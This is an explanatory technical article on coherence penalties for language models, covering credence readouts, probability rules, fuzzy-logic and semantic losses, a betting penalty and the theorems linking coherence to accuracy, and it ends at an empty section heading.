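# Coherence penalties for language models: training on the rules of probability, and whether it makes models more truthful

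## Coherent probabilities and how they are read from a language model

A coherence penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that grows when the probabilities the model gives to logically related statements break the rules of probability. For example, a model that gives 0.90 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.25 to "an albatross is not a bird" breaks one of those rules, because the two probabilities should add up to one. Training can adjust the model until they nearly do. Detecting the mistake requires no knowledge of albatrosses, which makes the method inexpensive. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether a model that stops making such mistakes also becomes more truthful.

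Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models' probability judgments were often incoherent. The judgments deviated systematically from the rules of probability, in ways that resemble the deviations of human subjects.

### From next-token probabilities to a credence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the model draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. None of these numbers is the probability that a statement is true, so anyone who wants that probability has to construct it from the token probabilities.

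The usual method is to ask a model a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities it assigns to the first token of the answer. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, ask a model questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and use the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the probability that the statement is true. Suppose the question is "Is an albatross a bird?" and the model assigns 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes", 0.08 to "No" and 0.02 to "no". The remaining 0.30 goes to tokens that begin other kinds of answers, such as "Sure" or "Albatrosses". The yes-type tokens total 0.60 and the no-type tokens total 0.10. Dividing the yes total by the sum of the two totals gives 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86.

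That number is a credence, the probability a model assigns to a statement being true, as read from its answers. The procedure that produced it is called the readout. A different readout would have given a different credence from the same model. For example, without the division, the credence in "an albatross is a bird" would be 0.60. The credence that the statement is false, calculated as one minus that, would be 0.40, even though the no-type tokens had a total probability of only 0.10.

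### The rules of coherence

A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world yields all of them. Research in this field relies mostly on four consequences of this definition. P(A) stands for the credence in statement A, and P(B | A) for the credence in B supposing A is true.

- Negation: P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
- Implication: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Every state of the world in which an albatross is a bird is also one in which it is an animal.
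- Conjunction: P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- Total probability: P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).

The last rule extends to any number of mutually exclusive possibilities. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests seven models on this rule with the same 1,590 prompts. In each prompt, the model has to infer from records which of several possibilities is true. Every query has an exact correct probability, so the paper scores coherence and accuracy separately.

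The table gives a set of invented credences and marks where they break the rules.

| Statement about an albatross | Credence | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bird | 0.90 | |
| It is not a bird | 0.25 | Negation: 0.15 above 1 − 0.90 |
| It is an animal | 0.80 | Implication: 0.10 below "it is a bird" |
| It can fly | 0.70 | Total probability: 0.10 below the 0.80 that the rule gives |
| It is a bird and can fly | 0.75 | Conjunction: 0.05 above "it can fly" |
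| It can fly, supposing it is a bird | 0.85 | |
| It can fly, supposing it is not a bird | 0.35 | |

The 0.80 in the fourth row is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.35. The calculation uses 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 as the probability of "not a bird", instead of the stated 0.25, to avoid counting the first error twice.

The third column attributes each clash to one statement only by convention. The rules determine whether two credences conflict, but not which one is wrong. For example, lowering "it is a bird" from 0.90 to 0.75 removes the negation and implication violations and shrinks the gap in total probability from 0.10 to 0.025, but it also moves the model away from the truth.

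### Coherence, accuracy, calibration, informativeness

Factual accuracy is how well a model's answers match the known truth values of statements. If a credence above 0.5 counts as "yes", the incoherent model in the table answers all five plain statements correctly. A model with 0.02 for "bird", 0.98 for "not a bird" and 0.05 for "animal" is coherent on those three statements and wrong about each of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why coherence and accuracy can differ. Coherence requires only that some probability distribution fit the model's responses, so one can check it without external labels, but that distribution may still describe the world very badly.

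A model is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of answers, so a calibrated model can still contradict itself about a single case. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers 0.7 when asked whether a claim has support and 0.6 when asked whether the same claim lacks support. The two answers should add up to 1 but add up to 1.3, and someone who checks only the first question won't notice.

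Confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated without showing which answers are reliable. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, describe a predictor that reports the model's overall accuracy on a set of questions as its confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on that set, but it assigns the same confidence to questions the model answers reliably and questions it answers by luck. The same predictor is badly calibrated on the subset of questions the model gets wrong, so a good calibration score applies only to a model on a particular set of questions.

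The constant predictor lacks something close to the fourth property, informativeness, which is how far credences lie from 0.5, whether or not they are right. A model that gives 0.5 to every statement and its negation satisfies the negation rule exactly but has no informativeness. One that gives 0.98 to "an albatross is a fish" is highly informative but wrong. When exactly one of three labels applies, the equivalent of the constant predictor gives 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each complement. Li and colleagues point out that such a system would pass every check in their test battery but convey nothing about the item. Distinguishing useful confidence from mere confidence again requires labels for which answers are correct, which Matta and colleagues use to measure whether correct answers receive higher confidence than incorrect ones.

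### Why the readout is a modelling choice

Matta and colleagues treat a model's credence as a latent quantity that one can only estimate from the model's behaviour, not read off its weights. A measured violation of the rules of probability could therefore mean either that the model's underlying judgments conflict or that the readout misreports consistent judgments. They suggest rephrasing as a partial test. If a readout stays stable when the wording changes and the violations persist, the violations more likely come from the model's judgments than from the readout.

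The choice of readout can have a large effect on measured coherence. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, using two readouts. For the first-token readout, they took the 100 most probable next tokens, ignored spaces and capitals, added up the probabilities of those equal to "yes" and those equal to "no", and rescaled the two sums to total one. For the written readout, they had the model state its probabilities as numbers. The credences for a statement and its negation summed to a total that differed from one by 0.293 on average with the first-token readout and by 0.122 with the written one, and the errors ran in opposite directions. With the first-token readout, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, whereas its written probabilities leaned towards accepting both.

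A readout can also hide incoherence. Matta and colleagues compared three readouts on a single reasoning model: a stated probability, the normalised probability of "True" against "False", and the share of 16 sampled answers that agree in meaning. The first two cluster near 1, and credences close to 1 satisfy many rules trivially, since 1 × 1 = 1. Under such saturated confidence, the model violated the implication rule on only 4.9 per cent of questions, compared with 31.0 per cent under sampling. Sampling has a weakness too, because it assumes that the variability of a model's answers is the same as its uncertainty about the world.

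The choice of answer tokens also has smaller effects. A model divides an answer's probability among different spellings, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of four variants of an answer such as "red", with and without a capital and a leading space. Rescaling can turn a tiny amount of probability on "yes" and "no" into a confident-looking credence, so Li and colleagues log the total before rescaling. It was usually high (a median of 0.968), but on questions of the form "is the label either X or Y?" it fell below 0.8 in 29.8 per cent of cases.

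Prompt format can greatly change a model's first token. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave chat models multiple-choice questions with a worked example that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token readout of Llama2-70b-Chat was then C about 85 per cent of the time, against 32.1 per cent under a plain instruction to begin with a letter. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the first token disagreed with the answer the model went on to write on 66.2 per cent of opinion questions, partly because the model refused to answer or opened with a word like "Sure". For the largest, the figure was 13.3 per cent. These are old models, so the rates should not be applied to current ones, though the mechanism still exists. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt and cautioned against relying on the first token alone.

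Much of the work on coherence penalties still uses the probability of "yes" because it is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so a training procedure can compute how to adjust them. A probability that the model writes out as text depends on a discrete choice of tokens, so the same calculation can't be applied directly. However, the penalty acts on the credence as the readout defines it, and the model's longer written answers may not change along with it.

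### A 2026 proposal: constraints on token predictions

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, propose a framework called ModelLog that does not require asking the model a question. It treats each token prediction as the proposition "this token is a valid continuation of this text", which is either true or false. Logical formulas connect these propositions. For example, if "alcohol" is a valid ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink", it should also be valid after "It is not true that when driving it is safe to drink", so the formula requires the two propositions to have the same truth value. The score is the total probability of all combinations of truth values that satisfy the formula, assuming the propositions are independent.

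This requires a probability that a token is valid. The raw next-token probability is a poor substitute because many valid continuations share a total probability of one. After "A computer is not an", the word "airplane" is valid, yet a small model gives it a probability of only 0.0055. ModelLog multiplies the odds of a token by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations, about 53 in this example, which it derives from the entropy (the spread) of the most probable tokens. The paper reports a rescaled probability of 0.58 for "airplane", against 0.001 after "A computer is an". Applying the paper's formula to its printed inputs instead gives about 0.23 and 0.002. The probability is still much higher after "not", but at 0.23 the example would fail the paper's test for negation.

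That test corrects for luck. An implication holds in three of the four combinations of two truth values, so a formula of this kind starts from a chance level of 0.75, whereas "exactly one of the two is true" starts from 0.5. With P(F) for the probability that a formula holds and P₀(F) for its chance level, the score is

(P(F) − P₀(F)) / (1 − P₀(F)),

which is 0 at chance and 1 when the formula is certain to hold.

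This score differs from coherence because it rewards confidence that fits the formula. Credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation are coherent but score 0. The albatross credences of 0.90 for "bird" and 0.80 for "animal" break the implication rule, but under independence the implication holds with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.82, which is better than chance.

Richardson and colleagues applied it to twelve pre-trained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On negation, the models beat chance in only 15.9 to 23.1 per cent of examples, and the results were also poor under other ways of rescaling. On implication, the larger models did worse. Within the Gemma-3 family, the share fell from 79.7 per cent for the smallest model to 45.2 per cent for the largest. One of their examples suggests why. After "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", the smallest model ranks "insect"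 (0.78) above "flea" (0.07), and the largest ranks "flea" (0.83) above "insect" (0.03). The largest model's answer is more specific, and it is hard to believe that the model doesn't class fleas as insects. More likely, the two words still compete for probability after the rescaling that was meant to prevent this. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Other results depend heavily on the rescaling. On pairs such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France", the largest Gemma-3 model beats chance in 23.8, 44.4 or 59.4 per cent of examples under three versions of it.

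The satisfaction probability is differentiable, so models can be trained on it, and its negative logarithm is already used as a coherence penalty. Ordinary next-token training is a special case in which the formula requires every token that actually occurred to be valid. Only one combination of truth values satisfies that formula, so no satisfiable constraint on the same tokens is stricter. Richardson and colleagues infer that replacing ordinary training with looser logical constraints may weaken the learning signal, and that such constraints may be more useful for choosing training examples. They have not tested either idea by training models at scale, and the framework so far handles only single-token predictions.

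## The penalties, in formulas

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in "an albatross is a bird" (A) and 0.2 in "an albatross is an animal" (B). Since A implies B, P(A) should be at most P(B). The table shows each penalty for this violation. All logarithms are natural.

| Penalty | Formula for "A implies B" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | max(0, P(A) − P(B)) | 0.70 |
| Direct violation, squared | max(0, P(A) − P(B))² | 0.49 |
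| Fuzzy logic, log-ratio form | max(0, log P(A) − log P(B)) | 1.50 |
| Semantic loss | −log(1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B))) | 1.27 |
| Betting penalty | max(0, P(A) − P(B)) / 2 | 0.35 |

The penalties use different scales, so a larger value doesn't mean a stricter penalty.

### Direct violation

A direct penalty is the amount by which credences violate a rule. For the implication, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For the negation rule, it is |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|, and the penalties for the other rules are written the same way. The incoherent albatross credences in the previous section violated the rules by 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.40.

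Squaring each violation before adding gives large violations more weight. The negation violation of 0.15 makes up 37.5 per cent of the plain total but half of the squared total of 0.045. Squaring also weakens the training signal as a violation shrinks, because the slope of x² is 2x. The slope is 1.4 at a violation of 0.7 but only 0.02 at 0.01, whereas the plain penalty has a slope of 1 at both.

Both versions penalize only violations of the rules written into the loss. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 0.4 probability of winning an election that only one can win. Any two of these probabilities sum to 0.8, so a penalty that checks candidates only in pairs is zero, even though all three sum to 1.2, which is incoherent.

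### Fuzzy-logic losses

Fuzzy logic replaces "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and words such as "and" and "implies" with arithmetic. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) used it to turn logical rules into losses for BERT, an early language model. The model predicted whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". The first sentence must therefore contradict the third, and a model that predicts otherwise breaks a rule even if nobody has labelled the three sentences.

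The paper lists three systems of fuzzy arithmetic. In the table, a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B, and the last two columns apply each system to 0.9 and 0.2.

| System | A and B | A or B | A implies B | "A implies B" | "Not B implies not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | min(1, b/a) | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if b ≥ a, otherwise b | 0.20 | 0.10 |
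| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Li, Gupta and colleagues chose the product system and used the negative logarithm of the degree of truth as the loss. For the albatross, this is −log(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.50. The logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, which gives the form max(0, log P(A) − log P(B)). This loss depends on the ratio of the two credences, so credences of 0.09 and 0.02 would also give a loss of 1.50, although their direct violation is 0.07. When a rule has several premises, the logarithms of their credences are added. If the model gives 0.9 to the entailment in the Berlin example, 0.8 to the contradiction between travelling and lunch, and 0.3 to the conclusion, the loss is log(0.9 × 0.8 / 0.3) = 0.88.

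The product system also includes ordinary training on labelled examples as a special case. A label amounts to the rule "true implies Y", where Y is the correct answer. "True" has degree 1, so the loss is −log P(Y), the standard cross-entropy loss for classification.

The weakness of fuzzy losses is that they can penalize logically equivalent formulas differently. "A implies B" and "not B implies not A" rule out the same case, a bird that isn't an animal. The product system gives them degrees of truth of 0.22 and 0.125, so replacing the first with the second raises the loss from 1.50 to 2.08. Writing the rule as "not A, or B" gives a degree of truth of 0.28 and a loss of 1.27. This happens because fuzzy arithmetic computes a formula's degree of truth from its parts, and equivalent formulas can have different parts.

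The Łukasiewicz system gives 0.30 to all three versions of the implication, and one minus that value is the direct violation of 0.7. But it gives different values to equivalent versions of other formulas. Suppose exactly one of three labels applies and the model gives each label 1/3. The constraint can be written as a list of the three permitted cases, each with one label true and the other two false, or as "at least one label is true, and no two are true together". Łukasiewicz arithmetic gives the first version a value of 0, completely false, and the second a value of 1, completely true.

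Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, ran into this problem when they tried Łukasiewicz arithmetic as a comparison method for image classification. They tested two encodings of "exactly one label", got no usable training signal from either and left the results out. One of the encodings in their appendix requires two of three labels to be true, so its failure is little evidence about fuzzy logic. The other is the "at least one, and no two together" version, whose value stayed within 0.01 of 1 whatever the classifier predicted.

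Other systems have numerical problems too. Li, Gupta and colleagues note that the Gödel implication has a jump and that a long "or" in Łukasiewicz arithmetic can produce zero gradients. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) ranks the systems partly by whether statements that are always true stay true. "A implies A" passes under the division rule, since a/a = 1, but the product system gives the equivalent "not A, or A" only 0.91 when a is 0.9. The paper recommends R-Product, a variant of the product system, on both theoretical and experimental grounds. A good choice of system reduces the problem of equivalent formulas but doesn't remove it, as the two product losses for the albatross rule show.

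### Semantic loss

Xu and colleagues designed semantic loss to depend only on which combinations of truth values a formula allows. For a constraint α over statements with credences p₁, …, pₙ, it is

−log Σ ∏ qᵢ,

where the sum runs over every assignment of truth values that satisfies α, and qᵢ is pᵢ if the assignment makes statement i true and 1 − pᵢ if it makes it false. Two statements have four assignments.

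| Bird | Animal | Probability | Allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Yes |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | No |

The probabilities of the allowed rows sum to 0.28, so the loss is −log 0.28 = 1.27. Rewriting the rule in an equivalent form doesn't change which rows are allowed, so the loss stays the same.

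The multiplication assumes that the truth values are independent. This is true of answers sampled in separate conversations, where 28 per cent of yes-or-no pairs drawn with these probabilities will obey the rule. In the world, however, being a bird and being an animal go together. A joint distribution with P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.2 can give "a bird but not an animal" any probability from 0.7 to 0.8. The direct penalty equals the lowest possible value, while semantic loss uses the value under independence, 0.72. Coherent credences can therefore still have a positive semantic loss. For example, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of −log 0.75 = 0.29.

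Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a list of axioms. One axiom is that a stricter constraint never has a lower loss. Another is that the loss for a single statement equals its cross-entropy loss, so a labelled fact is again a special case. A third is that the losses of constraints on separate statements add up, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities. The theorem therefore takes independence as a premise and can't justify it.

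In practice, the training objective is the existing loss plus w times the semantic loss. The right weight w varies with the task. Xu and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 in their experiments with partly labelled images, and 0.005 was always the best or close to it. For a task that required the network to output a valid path through a grid, they settled on 0.5.

### Compiling a formula into a circuit

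The sum has up to 2ⁿ terms for n statements, so writing it out soon becomes impossible as n grows. Computer scientists call this kind of sum weighted model counting, because a "model" in logic is an assignment that satisfies a formula. For arbitrary formulas the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any formula, which no known algorithm does in polynomial time.

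Many useful formulas have a structure that makes the sum much shorter. The allowed cases of the albatross rule split into "not a bird" and "a bird and an animal", so their total probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The parts must not overlap. Adding the probabilities of "not a bird" and "an animal" gives 0.30, which is too high because it counts the case "an animal but not a bird" twice.

Software called a knowledge compiler finds such splits. It rewrites the formula as a circuit of AND and OR gates, and the loss computation replaces AND with multiplication and OR with addition. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, give the properties that make this arithmetic correct:

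- The circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every AND gate concern different statements, which allows multiplication under independence.
- It is deterministic if at most one input of any OR gate can be true at a time, which allows addition.
- It is smooth if all inputs of an OR gate concern the same statements, so that no branch leaves a statement out of the calculation.

Their example combines the rules "a cat is an animal" and "a dog is an animal". Suppose the credences about some object are 0.9 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.2 for animal. The rules allow any truth values for cat and dog if the object is an animal, but require both to be false if it isn't. The total probability of the assignments that satisfy the rules is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.272, and the loss is 1.30. With twenty kinds of animal instead of two, 1,048,577 assignments satisfy the rules, but the same calculation needs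 only twenty multiplications and one addition.

A compiler turns each formula into a circuit once, before training. Computing the loss then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and a backward pass through the circuit gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each credence. Some formulas produce exponentially large circuits, but the rules in this field usually connect only a few statements, so their circuits are small.

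### The betting penalty

Andrews proposes a penalty that doesn't require a separate term for each rule. It treats each credence as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. A bettor may buy or sell any combination of bets at the model's prices, and the penalty is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. In symbols, it is

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

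Here ω is a possible state of the world, 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if statement i is true in that state and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the stake on statement i. A negative stake means the bettor sells the bet. The stakes must be limited because otherwise a bettor could double the guaranteed profit by doubling every bet.

For the albatross, the best strategy is to sell half a bet on "bird" for 0.45 and buy half a bet on "animal" for 0.10, which puts the bettor 0.35 ahead. If the albatross is a bird, the bettor owes 0.50 on the first bet but collects 0.50 on the second, because a bird is an animal. If it is neither, no more money changes hands. If it is an animal but not a bird, the bettor gains another 0.50. The guaranteed profit is therefore 0.35 per unit staked. This is half the direct violation because the bettor splits each unit between two bets.

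By linear programming duality, the number is also the smallest limit on the change to any single credence that still lets the whole set become coherent. Moving both albatross credences to 0.55 changes each by 0.35, and no smaller limit would be enough.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when no such guaranteed profit exists, so the penalty is zero for every coherent set of credences and positive for every incoherent one. It is positive in the election example, which pairwise rules miss. Selling a third of a bet on each candidate brings in 0.40. At most one candidate can win, so the payout is at most 0.33 and the guaranteed profit is about 0.07.

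The maximisation is a linear program, which standard software can solve in time polynomial in the numbers of statements and possible states. The number of states can make this slow, since n logically unrelated statements have 2ⁿ possible states. Andrews suggests choosing a list of states first, such as combinations of rain and sun in two cities, and building the statements from it. Every logical relation is then known in advance. He also suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and including paraphrases, so that a change in credence caused by wording alone counts as a violation.

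Andrews proposes the penalty but doesn't train a model on it. When the best stakes are unique, the derivative of the penalty with respect to a credence is minus the stake on that statement. This derivative is 0.5 for "bird" and −0.5 for "animal". The main obstacle to training is that his procedure has the model report its probabilities. If the model writes them as text, training requires either the yes-or-no readout instead or a method such as reinforcement learning, which can use the penalty as a score without differentiating it.

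### From the loss to the weights

The yes-or-no readout makes it possible to calculate how each weight of the model affects the loss. The direct penalty, P(A) − P(B), has a derivative of 1 with respect to P(A) and −1 with respect to P(B), so gradient descent lowers the credence in "bird" and raises the credence in "animal". The squared penalty and the betting penalty also have derivatives of equal size for both credences, whereas the log-ratio loss and semantic loss have a larger derivative for "animal" in this example.

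The credences depend on scores called logits, which the model computes for every token before converting them to probabilities. If the readout uses one "Yes" token and one "No" token and divides by their total, the credence is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_yes − s_no))),

where s_yes and s_no are the two logits. The slope of this function with respect to s_yes is P(1 − P), which is 0.09 for "bird" and 0.16 for "animal". The slope with respect to s_no is the same number with a minus sign. If training could adjust the logits directly with a step size of 1, the credence in "bird" would fall from 0.90 to about 0.88, the credence in "animal" would rise from 0.20 to about 0.26, and the penalty would shrink from 0.70 to 0.63. When the readout adds up several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", each one receives a share of the gradient proportional to its share of the yes total.

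Training can't set the logits directly, because the model calculates them using its weights. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through that calculation to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The two questions pass through the same weights, so their derivatives add up, and the optimiser changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same weights also produce the answers to every other question, so an update meant to correct two credences about albatrosses can affect what the model says about penguins, for better or worse.

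Dividing by the total probability of "Yes" and "No" also cancels out the logits of all other tokens, so they receive no gradient from the penalty. Without the division, the credence is the raw probability of "Yes", and the model can lower it by moving probability to "Sure" or an unrelated word instead of "No". This would shrink the penalty without changing the balance between yes and no.

### When the constraint applies to generated text

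So far, each credence has come from a single token after a fixed question, which takes one run of the model to compute. The probability that longer generated text satisfies a constraint is much harder to compute. Suppose the tenth token must be "bird". Its probability depends on the nine tokens before it, so the exact calculation has to sum over every possible sequence of those nine, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 2 × 10⁴² sequences. Ahmed and colleagues point out that for such models, computing the probability of even a single true-or-false condition is #P-hard. Compiling the constraint into a circuit doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the model's distribution.

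Their pseudo-semantic loss replaces the model's full distribution with a simpler one around a sampled text:

1. The model generates a text.
2. For each position, the algorithm substitutes every token in the vocabulary, keeps the rest of the text fixed and computes the probability of each resulting text.
3. It rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one at each position. This gives the probability of each token there, given all the other tokens.
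4. It treats the positions as independent and feeds their probabilities into the circuit for the constraint. The loss is the negative logarithm of the result.

Suppose a model answers two questions in one text, whether an albatross is a bird and whether it is an animal. The probabilities are 0.30 for yes-yes, 0.60 for yes-no, 0.02 for no-yes and 0.08 for no-no. The exact probability of obeying the rule is 0.40, because only yes-no violates it. Now suppose the sample is yes-no. Given "no" as the second answer, the first is "yes" with probability 0.60 / 0.68 = 0.88. Given "yes" as the first answer, the second is "no" with probability 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. The product, 0.59, approximates the probability of violating the rule, so the approximate probability of obeying it is 0.41.

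The approximation won't always be this close. Ahmed and colleagues measured how close it is for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The local distribution had an average entropy of 35 bits, against 81 bits for the model itself, so it covers a much smaller range of texts. Its divergence from the model near the sample was 4.8 bits, which they regard as low. The loss is therefore reasonably faithful near the texts the model samples, but a single sample gives no information about violations in very different texts. Step 2 also takes a lot of computation if done literally, requiring a million evaluations for a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

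In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used the loss to discourage GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of slurs and profanities. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic, according to an automated classifier. The rate was 34.1 per cent for the original model, 14.1 per cent after training on its own non-toxic text and 9.8 per cent when they added the loss to that training. Their other constraints concerned Sudoku grids and paths on a map. All these constraints restrict which tokens appear in the output. A coherence constraint on free text would also need a way to determine which statements the text asserts, which the loss doesn't provide.

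### Building negation into the computation

A penalty encourages coherence but doesn't guarantee it, and a model may still contradict itself on questions that training didn't cover. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) instead treat "not" as an operation on the model's probabilities. The model processes only the positive statement, and a separate rule subtracts its probability from one to get the probability of the negation. If the credence in "an albatross is a bird" is 0.9, the credence in "an albatross is not a bird" is 0.1. The negation rule therefore holds for every statement by construction, without any coherence training.

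They argue that training alone can't fix negation. A language model divides a total probability of one among all possible strings of words, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can sum to one only if every other string has probability zero. This is true of the probabilities of strings, but credences can still be coherent. The yes-or-no readout puts the statement and its negation in separate questions, so the two credences can sum to one.

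One of their tests uses sentences with a missing word. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris at 0.80, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. For "The capital of France is not", the method assigns 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95 to the same words. These numbers sum to 2 because more than one city can fail to be the capital. On 2,926 pairs of a prompt and its negation, BERT-large originally chose the same word for both in 970 cases, and the method reduced this to zero. This is largely by design, because the method reverses the ranking of the model's five best completions. In 162 cases the new completion made no sense.

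Asher and Bhar ran a more informative test, on inference between sentences. They combined Llama 2 7B's answers to positive questions with hand-written rules for negated ones. On a set of sentence pairs with negation, accuracy rose from 43 per cent for the model alone to 72 per cent. The rules had to identify which part of a sentence "not" applies to. In "a man with blue shoes was not sleeping", it applies to the sleeping, not the shoes. A penalty needs such analysis only to construct the training questions, and the trained model then answers without it.

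The method also passes on any error in the positive answer. If the model gives 0.02 to "an albatross is a bird", the method gives 0.98 to its negation. It does not correct the credences of 0.9 and 0.2 from the start of this section either, because "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is an animal" contain no logical word that could trigger an operation. The link between the two statements depends on what "bird" and "animal" mean, so someone has to supply the rule that enforces it, either as a term in a penalty or as a further constraint on the model's output.

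## What mathematics says about coherence and accuracy

Two theorems describe the benefits of having coherent credences. De Finetti's theorem concerns bets, and the accuracy-dominance theorem concerns errors. Both follow from the same geometric result, but neither guarantees that training a model with a coherence penalty will make it more accurate.

### De Finetti's theorem

The betting penalty rests on a theorem that goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). A finite set of credences is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at those credences, that guarantees the bettor a profit.

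One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If all the credences come from one probability distribution, the price of every bet equals its expected payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an expected profit of zero, so the profit can't be positive in every state.

To see the other half, suppose a model gives 0.8 to a statement A and 0.6 to its negation, which we can plot as the point (0.8, 0.6). The two possible states are (1, 0), where A is true, and (0, 1), where it is false. Coherent credences are averages of the possible states, weighted by the states' probabilities, so here they form the line segment between the two points. For the statements "it is a bird" and "it is an animal", the possible states are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent credences form the triangle with those corners. Mathematicians call such a shape the convex hull of its corners.

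The point (0.8, 0.6) lies off the line because its coordinates sum to 1.4. Its projection, the nearest coherent point, is (0.6, 0.4), found by subtracting half of the excess from each credence. The difference between the two points, (0.2, 0.2), gives the stakes for a bet that is certain to win. The bettor sells 0.2 of a bet on each statement, collects 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, and pays out 0.20 because exactly one of the statements is true. The guaranteed profit is 0.08, or 0.20 per unit staked. The same method works against every incoherent set of credences.

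### The proof for squared error

The Brier score of a set of credences is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its statement, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score means greater accuracy. The accuracy-dominance theorem implies that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower Brier score in every possible state. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) credits the first proof to de Finetti's 1974 work.

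Let q be the incoherent credences, π their projection and w the truth values in any possible state.

1. The coherent set is convex, so it contains the whole line between π and w.
2. The angle at π between the lines to q and to w is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from π towards w would lead to a coherent point closer to q, but π is already the closest.
3. For such an angle, Pythagoras' theorem becomes the inequality |q − w|² ≥ |q − π|² + |π − w|².

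The left side is the Brier score of the original credences, and the last term is the score of the projection. Projecting therefore lowers the score by at least |q − π|², whatever the state of the world. In the example, the score falls by at least 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

| State | Score of (0.8, 0.6) | Score of (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| A is false | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

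The improvement can exceed the minimum. The albatross credences from the previous section, 0.9 for "bird" and 0.2 for "animal", project to 0.55 for both. The score falls by the minimum, 0.245, if the albatross is a bird or isn't an animal, and by 0.945 if it is an animal but not a bird.

However, the theorem applies only to the total error. An albatross is a bird, so lowering the credence for "bird" from 0.9 to 0.55 raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.20. The total improves only because the error for "animal" falls from 0.64 to 0.20. The score would be worse on a test that included only the bird question.

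The theorem also doesn't cover the share of right answers, which many experiments report. A model with credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in its negation answers "yes" to both, so it gets exactly one right. After projection to 0.6 and 0.4, it answers "yes" only to A, so it gets both right if A is true and both wrong if A is false.

### Other measures of accuracy

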